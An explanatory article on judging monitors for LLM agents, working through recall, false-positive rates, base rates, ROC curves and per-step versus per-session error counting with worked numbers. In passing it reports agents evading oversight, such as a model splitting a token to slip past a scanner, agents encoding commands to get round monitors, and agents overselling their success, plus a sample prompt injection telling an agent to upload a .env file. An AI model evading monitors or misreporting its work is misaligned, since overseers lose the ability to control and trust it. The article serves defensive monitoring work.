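# Judging whether a monitor for LLM agents catches enough more attacks to justify its extra false alarms

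## What a monitor does and how its errors are counted

An LLM agent is a large language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, fetch web pages or send messages on someone's behalf, often for many steps without asking. A monitor examines what the agent reads, reasons and does, and flags whatever looks like an attack or serious misbehaviour. It may contain one or more detectors, such as a set of fixed rules, a small classifier trained on earlier cases, or a second language model instructed to judge the first. "Attack" here means either an instruction that an outsider plants for the agent to find or a harmful act by the agent itself. Studies differ in which of these they count.

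Monitors miss some attacks and flag some innocent work, and a change that reduces misses usually increases false alarms. Choosing between two monitors, or deciding whether to add a detector, therefore means weighing extra catches against extra false alarms. This first requires counting both kinds of error in the same way for both monitors.

### Inside one agent session

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing build. The agent writes out some reasoning, then issues a tool call, such as a command to read a file. The tool output, in this case the file's contents, enters the agent's context, which is the text from which the model produces its next step. This cycle repeats until the agent reports back. Now suppose one of the files contains an instruction to post the project's .env file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, to an outside address "for validation".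 This instruction is a prompt injection, and if the agent complies, its next tool call uploads the file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system of the company's coding agent, discusses a similar case.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points where a monitor can look for an attack: at startup, on the user's input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, on the final output, and at shutdown. In the build session, the planted line is visible after the file read, and the upload is visible before the second tool call. An operator who can read the agent's reasoning might also see it justify the upload between those two points.

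Anthropic checks at two of these places. A probe scans tool outputs before they reach the agent, and a classifier judges proposed actions before they run. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed tool outputs because they can contain hostile text. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions. Giving it tool calls alone produced the fewest misses, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested. The choice of input therefore affects the balance between misses and false alarms before anyone sets a threshold.

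Some misbehaviour only shows up across several steps. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that encountered a scanner for authentication tokens when it tried to use a credential. The model split the token into two fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole string. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the entire trajectory, meaning the record of the session so far.

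A "case" can be a single action or a whole session, so a per-action error rate has to be converted before it can be compared with a per-session rate. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of benign actions. If a session sends 200 benign actions to the classifier and the errors are independent, which is probably not quite true, the chance of at least one false alarm in that session is about 55%.

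Systems also respond to flags in different ways. The mildest response is a log entry, but Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that someone who knows the field still has to read the entry and decide whether the agent did anything wrong. Anthropic's probe adds a warning to the agent's context. Anthropic's classifier blocks the action and returns the reason, and the agent usually finds another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system turns to a person, or ends the process if no one is available. OpenAI's trajectory monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume it if the alarm was false. A false alarm can therefore cause anything from one retry to hours of stalled work, as well as other kinds of problems.

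### Four outcomes and three rates

Whatever the response, each case ends in one of four ways.

| | The monitor flags it | The monitor does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **The case is an attack** | Catch (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **The case is benign** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

Three rates summarise the table, and they differ in what they divide by:

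- Recall = catches ÷ (catches + misses). This is the share of attacks that the monitor flags. Many papers write it as the true-positive rate, or TPR.
- False-positive rate (FPR) = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes). This is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags.
- Precision = catches ÷ (catches + false alarms). This is the share of flagged cases that are attacks.

A monitor with an FPR of 1% flags one benign case in a hundred, but this doesn't mean that 99% of its flags are right. Precision, the share of flags that are right, also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all monitored cases that are attacks. The base rate can't be determined from recall and FPR.

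In Anthropic's published test, the full classifier ran on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. It missed 17% of the dangerous actions, for a recall of 83% (43 of 52), and blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls (about 40). These results don't give a meaningful precision. Dangerous actions made up 52% of everything blocked (43 of 83), but the engineers collected the two sets separately, and the combined rate of about one dangerous action in 200 calls isn't believed to match real use. The recall figure is also rather uncertain, because a single action moves it by almost two points and the set contains only actions that an employee denied or somebody flagged afterwards.

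Recall alone is not enough to judge a monitor, since one that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts of a coding session. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). This gap in recall is large and probably real, but we also need the classifier's FPR on ordinary commands to know how much legitimate work it would block.

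### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Many detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a score becomes a flag. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies agents that covertly pursue their own goals, uses a typical design in which a prompted language model scores the agent's visible behaviour. (The study's term for the model and prompt together is "monitor"; here they are a detector.) Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and FPR each rise or stay the same. The recall and FPR at the chosen threshold are the monitor's operating point.

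Suppose a monitor assigns scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3 to four attacks, and scores of 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1 to five benign sessions.

| Flag scores of at least | Attacks flagged | Benign sessions flagged | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 75% | 20% |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Some texts, such as the numerical-methods tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), replace the FPR with the true-negative rate, which is 1 minus the FPR, so the curve is mirrored.

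The area under the curve (AUROC, or just AUC) summarizes all of this in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case. In the example, the attack scores higher in 16 of the 20 attack–benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. The statistic dates to 1940s radar analysis, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) notes, and it is still a standard way to compare classifiers.

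### Why a good ranking score does not settle the matter

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases across all thresholds, but an operator runs the detector at one threshold, nearly always one with a low FPR. On 100,000 benign sessions, an FPR of 10% means 10,000 false alarms, yet 90% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis covers FPRs higher than that. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* objects to the standard AUROC on these grounds, because at high FPRs the false alarms would overwhelm the more expensive oversight behind the monitor. A logarithmic version gives more weight to low FPRs, but it is sensitive to a parameter the researcher has to choose and becomes noisy on small samples.

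Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different recall under the same limit on FPR. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, shows two ROC curves with equal areas under them. If the operator keeps the FPR below 10%, one reaches a recall of 80% and the other only 50%.

The order can even reverse. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a range of detectors and tested them on data from other sources, including a set of 384 harmful prompts and 384 benign ones. An "attack" in this set is a harmful request, which is a looser notion than an injected instruction. Three of their detectors, with results averaged over three training splits:

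| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 0.673 | 11.1% | 27.8% | 40.1% |
| Score for meaning, with uncertain prompts sent to another detector | 0.784 | 0.0% | 22.7% | 50.4% |
| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | 0.868 | 43.6% | 58.3% | 63.0% |

The second detector has a clearly higher AUROC than the first, but at an FPR of 1% it catches no attacks, while the first, a crude word counter, catches one in nine. The second detector is ahead only at an FPR of 10%. These results are uncertain, because 1% of 384 benign prompts allows just three false alarms, and the second detector's recall at an FPR of 5% varied widely between splits. Still, an operator who could tolerate an FPR of at most 1% and chose between these two by AUROC would have picked the detector that caught nothing. AUROC is still somewhat informative,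 since in the comparison with RoBERTa the detector with the higher AUROC is ahead at every FPR shown.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Its monitor looks for failures such as loops and drift from the goal, rather than attacks, and accumulates evidence over successive steps. On 1,882 agent runs from an outside benchmark, it had an AUROC of 0.745. With the threshold set for a false-alarm budget of 5%, it detected 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging one run in twenty at random would. On a second benchmark, its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779, but it detected 31.1% of the unsafe runs. Dubey attributes the first result largely to timing, because 61% of the failures in that benchmark ended within three steps of their onset, too soon for the evidence to build up.

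AUROC compares one attack with one benign case, so it does not depend on the proportion of attacks in the data. The common complaint that AUROC is "optimistic" when attacks are rare is therefore wrong, or at least badly put, and *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects it as underspecified and untrue. However, when attacks are rare, the low-FPR end of the curve is the part that matters, and AUROC can hide what happens there because it averages over the whole curve.

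*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) goes much further. Its author knows of no use of the ROC curve that coherently informs a clinical decision. Recall and FPR both start from the patient's true condition, which the doctor does not know. The doctor needs the probability of illness given the test result, much as a reviewer needs the probability that a flagged action is a real attack. This seems a valid objection to choosing monitors by their ROC curves alone, but the two rates are still useful. Combined with the base rate, they give the expected number of catches and false alarms, and an operator can assign a value to each.

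### Monitors A and B

In this invented example, an organisation's agents run 100,000 sessions a week, of which 100 contain an attack and 99,900 are benign. The organisation uses Monitor A and could replace it with Monitor B. Each monitor flags or passes a whole session.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 80% |
| FPR | 1% | 2% |
| Attacks caught per week | 70 | 80 |
| Attacks missed per week | 30 | 20 |
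| False alarms per week | 999 | 1,998 |

Switching from A to B adds 10 catches and 999 false alarms a week, or about 100 extra false alarms for each extra catch. The change looks better in percentages, because recall rises by ten points and FPR by only one. The table also doesn't show that B is the better detector, since A might reach the same operating point with a lower threshold.

Whether 10 more catches are worth 999 more false alarms depends on how much harm an attack would do and what happens to a session when the monitor flags it. Before considering either, a security officer worried about a stolen customer database may say yes, and the person who has to read the flags may say no.

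## Counting alarms at the real rate of attacks

Monitor A flags 1,069 sessions a week, and only 70 of them contain an attack, so its precision is about 6.5%. Someone who knew only that it catches 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign sessions would probably guess a much higher figure. They would be overlooking how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

### From Bayes' rule to precision

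Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged case is an attack:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)]

The top line is the share of all cases that are attacks and get a flag. The bottom line adds the share of all cases that are benign and get a flag. If we keep both monitors exactly as they are and change only the base rate, 100,000 sessions produce the following:

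| Base rate | Attacks | Caught by A | False alarms from A | Precision of A | Extra false alarms per extra catch, switching from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 7,000 | 900 | 89% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 700 | 990 | 41% | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 70 | 999 | 6.5% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 1,000 |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, because nearly all sessions are benign in every row, while the number of attacks caught falls tenfold with each row. The last column matters most for choosing between the two monitors. When one session in ten contains an attack, Monitor B raises less than one extra false alarm for each extra attack it catches, and few operators would hesitate to choose it, but that figure rises to a thousand when only one session in 10,000 contains an attack.

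The rule is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flagged session is an attack equal the odds before the flag multiplied by recall ÷ FPR, which is 70 for Monitor A and 40 for Monitor B. At a base rate of 0.1%, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so a flag from A raises them to 70 to 999, a precision of 6.5%. Monitor A is still useful at this precision, because a reviewer finds an attack in about one in 15 of the sessions it flags, compared with one in 1,000 sessions read at random.

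### The argument in intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that watches computers for break-ins. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, credits him with publishing it first. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test is positive for 99 of the 100 who are sick and for 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

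Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 70% recall at the same FPR, 58% of its alarms would be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, with records grouped into events of ten, the security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

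From this he concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. This is right in practice, although when precision is low, doubling recall improves it about as much as halving the FPR does. Recall can't go above 100%, so raising it from 70% can improve precision by a factor of about 1.4 at most. The FPR can be reduced by a much larger factor. At a base rate of 0.1%, Monitor A would need an FPR of 0.07%, about a fourteenth of what it has, for half of its flags to be right.

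Axelsson chose half because he assumed that a human operator would tolerate roughly one false alarm for every real one. He admitted that nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would have lost faith in the device by that point. This is weak evidence for a precise limit, and a cheap automatic review could handle many more false alarms than a person, but the same arithmetic applies to whatever limit the operator chooses.

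He also calculated the probability that an unflagged event is innocent. It is close to 100% for almost any detector, so it is little help in judging how good a detector is. Of the sessions that Monitor A passes, 99.97% are benign, compared with 99.9% for a monitor that never flags anything.

### What a benchmark's attack share does to precision

Researchers fill their test sets with attacks because a set with only three attacks would hardly measure recall. As with Anthropic's two sets of actions, the resulting precision reflects the share of attacks the researchers chose rather than the share in real use.

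*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 9,429 coding-agent sessions built from 127 patterns of real incidents. Here, an attack is a "rogue" session, in which the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm, for example by sending out credentials or installing a backdoor. Language models wrote the sessions in pairs, matching each rogue session with a clean one in which the agent does the same task faithfully. Annotators with security backgrounds then reviewed every session and marked the step at which each rogue one diverges.

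Felicia and colleagues' best detector was an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini with a safety prompt, which read each session one step at a time. On a separate set of 108 rogue and 108 clean sessions, it caught 103 of the rogue sessions (a recall of 95.4%) and wrongly flagged 6 of the clean ones (an FPR of 5.6%), so about 94% of its flags were right. They projected that, with the same recall and FPR, its precision would fall to 60% at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue sessions in their larger test set.

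At the 0.1% base rate of our invented organisation, the judge's precision would be about 1.7%. (We calculated this from their two rates; they didn't calculate it themselves.) The judge would catch about 95 of the week's 100 attacks and raise about 5,600 false alarms, more than five times as many as Monitor A.

Both projections are rough, because the FPR comes from six false alarms. A standard 95% interval for six in 108 runs from about 2.6% to 11.6%. If we hold recall fixed, this puts precision between 42% and 76% at the higher base rate, and between 0.8% and 3.5% at the lower one. The clean sessions also use the same tasks as the rogue ones, so they probably look more suspicious than ordinary work, and the judge's FPR on everyday traffic could well be lower.

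Felicia and colleagues call an 8.1% rate of rogue sessions realistic, and even conservative, because other studies report higher failure rates: 23.9% in ToolEmu, which tests agents in simulated environments, and 62.5–82.2% in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by agents. This comparison seems mistaken, because those benchmarks measure how often agents fail when someone has set out to find failures, which is weak evidence of how often ordinary sessions go wrong. StepShield uses generated data partly because genuine rogue events in production were too rare for statistical evaluation, which suggests a much lower rate. At 8.1%, an organisation with 100,000 sessions a week would have 8,100 rogue ones.

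Still, a base rate of 8.1% is much more realistic than the 50% of a balanced set, and it is low enough to expose a bad detector. StepShield's set of 847 text-matching rules had a recall of 86.1% and an FPR of 77.8%. At a base rate of 8.1%, its precision is 8.9%, so a flag barely raises the probability of an attack above the base rate.

Attacks are rarer in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026). One agent holds a secret, such as a deployment token, that its operator has told it never to share, and a second agent keeps asking for it for up to 20 rounds. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, scores each call to the model before the model writes any output. A call counts as an attack if its output contains the secret. On test episodes with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 31 of the 38 leaking calls (82%) and 5.5% of the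 calls in episodes where the agent never leaked the secret.

Only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks, because just 38 of the 1,825 calls (2.1%) leaked anything. Even that base rate is high, since another agent was pressing for the secret in every episode. If one call in 1,000 leaked and the error rates stayed the same, the share of flagged calls that were real leaks would work out to about 1.5%.

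### Steps, documents and sessions

Raghav's 1,825 calls come from 89 episodes, of which 38 contain a leak. The base rate is therefore 2.1% if we count calls and 43% if we count episodes, for the same agents and the same leaks. Error rates change with the unit as well, which is how Anthropic's 0.4% per action became about 55% for a session of 200 actions. In general, if a monitor flags a session whenever it flags any step, wrongly flags a benign step with probability p, and makes independent errors, the chance that it flags a benign session of N steps is

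1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1% and N = 50, this is 39.5%.

| FPR per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

A step-by-step monitor needs an FPR of about 0.02% per step, or one false alarm in 5,000 steps, to keep the FPR at 1% for 50-step sessions. Monitor A has that session-level FPR if its sessions are 50 steps long. A session-level FPR also holds only for sessions of a certain length. If an organisation gives its agents longer tasks, false alarms per session rise even though the monitor hasn't changed.

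Long documents cause the same problem. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies planted instructions that stay dormant until a trigger, such as the user saying "thanks". Its detector, DeFuse, scores overlapping windows of 15 words and flags a document if any window scores above the threshold. A 2,000-word document with a planted instruction has 402 windows, and at an FPR of 1% per window the formula gives a 98% chance of at least one false alarm.

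This 98% is calculated, but Szczepaniak and colleagues also measured the effect on 500 benign documents of each length. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, DeFuse wrongly flagged 6.4% of 20-word documents, 30.6% of 100-word documents, 85.6% of 500-word documents and all of the 2,000-word documents. Its AUROC never fell below 0.997, so it still ranked documents almost perfectly even when it flagged all the long ones. The measured rates imply an FPR of about 2% per window at 100, 500 and 1,000 words, so the independence formula fits quite well here even though neighbouring windows share most of their words.

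The proposed remedy is to solve the formula for the false-positive rate (FPR) per window. For a document of N windows and a document-level FPR of α, that rate should be 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N). With α = 1% and 402 windows, this allows one false alarm in about 40,000 windows. The threshold then has to vary with document length. A threshold set for a 5% FPR on 100-word emails wrongly flagged 83.9% of full-length government reports, which average 1,335 windows.

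False alarms in agent sessions often cluster. An unusual task can set off a detector at many steps, while a routine one never does. In Raghav's study, episodes in which the agent resisted the attack had a median of 23 scored calls. At the nominal false positive rate of 5% per call, independent errors would put at least one flag in about 69% of these episodes. The actual figure was 59%. Clustering helped a little, but stopping the agent at every flag would still have been unworkable.

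An operator who doesn't know how strongly errors cluster can use the union bound, under which the chance of at least one false alarm in a session is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, state it for monitors that raise an alarm if they flag any fragment of an agent's work. With 50 steps and p = 0.02%, the session-level FPR is at most 1%, whether or not the errors are independent. At low error rates, the bound is close to the exact formula for independent errors, which would allow 0.0201% per step instead of 0.02%. At p = 1% the bound is looser, giving 50% where the exact formula gives 39.5%. The session-level FPR also can't be lower than p, the value it would have if every error fell in the same few sessions.

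Hu and Wang also bound the recall of such a monitor. What is visible at each step limits how far any detector's recall can exceed its FPR, and this limit is the total variation distance between attack and benign steps. Session-level recall can't exceed the sum of these distances plus the sum of the per-step FPRs. If an attacker spreads the harm over 50 steps so that the distance is only 0.1% at each, a monitor with a per-step FPR of p = 0.02% can catch at most 6% of these attacks, and lowering the threshold mostly adds false alarms. A monitor that reads the steps together can do better, because the bound assumes that each step is judged separately. False alarms add up in a similar way when an OR rule combines several detectors.

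### Choosing the unit

Whether to count false alarms per call or per session should depend on what happens after a flag. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the per-call FPR gives the workload. If a flag stops the agent, the operator needs to know how many innocent sessions would be stopped. Raghav's probe needs very different thresholds for these two uses. A threshold that flags about one unyielding episode in twenty catches only 26% of the leaking episodes (10 of 38), while the looser per-call threshold catches 82% of leaking calls. He chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the tradeoff, so even the 26% may be slightly too high.

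The worst mistake is to mix per-step and per-session rates. Suppose a vendor's detector has a recall of 70% and an FPR of 1%, both per step, and our organisation's sessions have 50 steps, with a single harmful step in each attack. The detector would flag about 39,500 benign sessions a week, and about 0.2% of the flagged sessions would contain an attack. Combining the per-step rates with the per-session base rate of 0.1% in Bayes' rule gives a precision of 6.5%, about thirty times too high.

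Session-level recall would also appear to improve, from 70% to about 82%. The extra 12 points come from attack sessions in which the detector missed the harmful step and flagged a harmless one by chance. Whether to count these as catches depends on how alarms are reviewed. A reviewer who reads the whole session may well find the attack, but one who checks only the flagged step will dismiss the alarm.

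Something like this happened in StepShield. In rogue sessions, more than three-quarters of the alerts from the text-matching rules came before the agent had done anything wrong, on average five steps too early. The rules' recall of 86.1% counts all of these alerts as detections. For the LLM judge, 93% of detections came at or after the first rogue step, so its recall roughly measures how often it caught rogue behavior. When a vendor reports recall per session, it is worth asking when in the session the alerts came.

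### Estimating how common attacks are

All of this needs a base rate, and published figures vary enormously because they count different things.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) looked for planted instructions by searching 1.2 billion web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for known phrases. It found 20,350 candidate pages and verified 9,676 of them, or about one in every 124,000 pages searched. An agent that read 20 random pages per session would meet such an instruction in about 0.016% of sessions. But agents don't read pages at random, and the verified pages are on only 285 hosts. How often an agent meets these instructions therefore depends on which sites it visits, and might range from never, if it visits none of those hosts, to every day, if it works with just one of them.

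The count probably misses some attacks. According to the website trackr.live, the researchers regard it as a lower bound, because a search for known phrases can miss disguised and non-English instructions, and Common Crawl may under-represent pages behind a login. The count also includes text that isn't an attack, since an instruction aimed at AI systems need not be malicious. When Google scanned Common Crawl for the same purpose, many of the first hits were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that Google then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives, and what remained included pranks, search-engine optimisation and helpful guidance as well as some real attacks. Using raw matches as the base rate would therefore count false positives as attacks.

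The rate of attacks also changes over time. Google saw a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Most of what it found was unsophisticated, so the figure is little evidence of what skilled attackers are doing. They may also become more active once they have a method that works.

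Misbehaviour by the agent itself seems to be much more common, at least under broad definitions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used an LLM judge to examine 8,600 real sessions. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens review or monitoring without permission, and 1.8% contained severe overselling, in which it misleads the user about its success. Behaviour counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production.

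The base rate depends heavily on what counts as an attack. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic and had found agents encoding commands to get around monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage or scheming. An operator who counts every evasion of a monitor as an attack would estimate a base rate well above zero from this report, while counting only deliberate sabotage would leave no cases.

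If Monitor A's recall and false positive rate held for both kinds of attack, which is doubtful, its precision would be about 58% at a base rate of 1.9% and about 1% at a base rate of 0.016%.

Rates that come from a judge also include the judge's own mistakes. The share of sessions it flags is recall × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate), so

base rate = (share flagged − FPR) ÷ (recall − FPR)

Suppose a judge flags 1.9% of sessions and has a recall of 80%. If it never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 2.4%. With an FPR of 1%, the true rate is 1.1%, and with an FPR of 1.9%, it is zero. When the measured rate is this low, a small FPR can account for all of it. In the study that reported the 1.9% figure, a second model argued against every severe verdict, and researchers reviewed the disagreements by hand while they refined the judge's instructions. This should remove many false alarms, but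 it can't recover cases that the judge missed.

An operator's own traffic is a better source than any of these, if someone also reads sessions the monitor did not flag. Suppose our organisation doesn't know its base rate. Reviewers read all 1,069 of Monitor A's flags and confirm 70 attacks. They then read a random sample of 1,000 of the 98,931 unflagged sessions and find no attacks, which is the most likely result even if the unflagged sessions contain 30. When a random sample of n cases contains no attack, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ n, here 0.3%, or nearly 300 missed attacks. The week may therefore have had anywhere from 70 to about 370 attacks, a base rate of 0.07% to 0.37%. Any attacks the reviewers read but failed to recognise would raise both ends of that range.

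This range is wide, but a single number would hide uncertainty that affects the decision. At an attack rate of 0.07%, switching from Monitor A to Monitor B adds about 143 false alarms for each extra attack caught. At 0.37%, it adds about 27. If the switch looks right at both ends of the range, or wrong at both, the organisation can decide now. Otherwise it should read more unflagged sessions first, and repeat the exercise from time to time because attacks may become more frequent.

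## Comparing two monitors at the same number of flags

Monitor B catches 80 attacks a week and Monitor A catches 70, but B also raises twice as many false alarms. Almost any monitor that produces a score will catch more attacks if its operator lowers the threshold. Before crediting B with ten extra catches, the organisation should find out what percentage of attacks A would catch if it flagged 2% of benign sessions, as B does. Suppose A would catch 78%.

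| | A, current threshold | A, lower threshold | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| FPR | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Attacks caught per week | 70 | 78 | 80 |
| False alarms per week | 999 | 1,998 | 1,998 |

Eight of the ten extra catches come from flagging more sessions, which the organisation could do while keeping A. At this FPR, B catches two more attacks a week than A. The organisation therefore has to decide separately whether eight more catches justify 999 more false alarms, or about 125 per catch, and whether two further catches justify the expense of replacing A. If A had caught 81% of attacks at an FPR of 2%, B would be the worse monitor at that rate, even though its advertised recall is ten points higher than A's.

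Comparing false alarms at the same recall can also help. Suppose A needs an FPR of 2.5% to catch 80% of attacks. It would then raise about 2,500 false alarms a week, about 500 more than B at the same recall. The person who reads the flags may care more about avoiding those 500 false alarms than about catching two more attacks.

### Running the comparison

The comparison needs scores from both monitors, not just flags, and both must score the same cases. If a monitor flags a session whenever any step crosses the threshold, the session's score is its highest step score. The procedure is then:

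1. Run both monitors on benign sessions that nobody used to train or tune either of them, and sort each monitor's scores from highest to lowest.
2. Choose an FPR and find the threshold at which each monitor flags that share of the benign sessions. With 10,000 benign sessions and an FPR of 1%, each monitor should flag its 100 highest-scoring sessions.
3. Apply the two thresholds to the same set of attacks and record each monitor's recall.
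4. Repeat this at several FPRs, such as 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%.

The two thresholds will usually differ, which doesn't matter. A score of 0.9 may be as common from one monitor as a score of 0.4 is from the other.

The last step matters because the size of a gain often depends on the false-alarm budget. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares a detector that uses an agent's observable behaviour with one that also uses the model's internal activations. On 762 held-out requests, adding the activations raised recall by 8.3 points at a 5% budget but only 3.4 points at a 10% budget.

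Under the same 10% budget, the observable-only detector had an FPR of 10.5% on these requests, while the joint detector had an FPR of 7.2%. The joint detector caught more attacks with fewer false alarms, so its lead would probably be larger than 3.4 points at equal FPRs. A comparison should always report both the FPR the operator aimed for and the FPR each monitor reached.

Many operators have a fixed number of reviews to spend and no particular FPR in mind. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write this flag budget as a constraint:

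recall × attacks + FPR × benign cases ≤ K

When attacks are rare, matching two monitors on the number of flags is nearly the same as matching them on false positive rate (FPR). At an FPR of 2%, Monitor A flags 2,076 sessions a week and Monitor B flags 2,078. Matching on flags is more practical because the operator can set the threshold without labeling any sessions. They can sort last week's sessions by score and flag the top K, where K is the number of cases the staff can handle.

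With a fixed K, the FPR also depends on traffic. If reviewers can read 1,000 sessions a week, the monitor can have an FPR of roughly 1% on 100,000 sessions, but only about 0.5% on 200,000. Provost and Fawcett point out that growth in volume alone can therefore change which classifier is best.

Two monitors can also be compared at the same recall, provided that both reach it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses thresholds meant to catch 80% of attacks. When attacks made up 2% of cases, 7.6% of the cases one detector flagged were attacks, compared with 23.8% for a recurrent neural network. But the network caught only 68.2% of the test attacks, so it was flagging less than intended, which probably explains some of its higher precision.

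### Dominance and crossing curves

One operating point dominates another if its recall is at least as high, its FPR is at least as low, and it is strictly better on at least one of the two. The choice between them then doesn't depend on how bad a missed attack is relative to a false alarm. The LLM judge of Felicia and colleagues dominates their text-matching rules, with higher recall and a far lower FPR. Monitor B dominates A at the lowered threshold, but not at A's current one.

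One monitor dominates another if its whole ROC curve lies on or above the other's. This seems to be uncommon. Provost and Fawcett cite an earlier comparison of six learning methods on six medical data sets, in which no method dominated on any data set. They themselves tested ten other data sets and found a dominant method on only one. These were older methods on fairly small data sets, so the results are weak evidence about agent monitors, but they are a good reason to check several budgets.

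Provost and Fawcett also give a simple example of two curves that cross, using 50 attacks and 50 benign cases. The first detector recognises 20 of the attacks and ranks them at the top. The second recognises 20 of the benign cases and ranks them at the bottom. Each orders the remaining 80 cases at random. If the operator can flag 20 cases, the first detector catches 20 attacks and the second catches 12.5 on average. At 50 flags, they catch the same number on average. At 80 flags, the second catches all 50 attacks, while the first catches 42.5 on average.

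Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.7. At an FPR of 1%, however, the detector that spots obvious attacks catches 40.6% of attacks, while the one that clears obviously innocent cases catches 1.7%. Clearing innocent cases helps only when the operator flags a large share of the traffic, but it counts as much toward the AUROC as spotting obvious attacks.

Real language models can also have nearly equal AUROCs but different detection rates at a low FPR. *SPARC* (2026), which is about recognising people from how they speak rather than monitoring agents, uses GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B to score whether two samples share a speaker. Their AUROCs are 0.790 and 0.789. At an FPR of 1%, GPT-5-mini accepts 27.7% of the true matches and Llama accepts 13.3%. At an FPR of 0.1%, they accept 12.1% and 1.1%.

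### Mixing two thresholds at random

An organisation can also reach points between two known operating points by choosing between them at random. If it flips a fair coin to send each session either to Monitor A, at its current threshold, or to Monitor B, its average recall will be 75% and its average FPR 1.5%. This is true even if the two monitors make the same mistakes, because only one monitor checks each session. The organisation can reach any point on the straight line between A and B by weighting the coin.

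The ROC convex hull is the upper boundary of what an operator can reach in this way. Provost and Fawcett prove that, whatever the base rate and the loss from each kind of error, some point on the hull has the lowest expected loss. An operator can therefore ignore any monitor whose whole curve lies below the hull.

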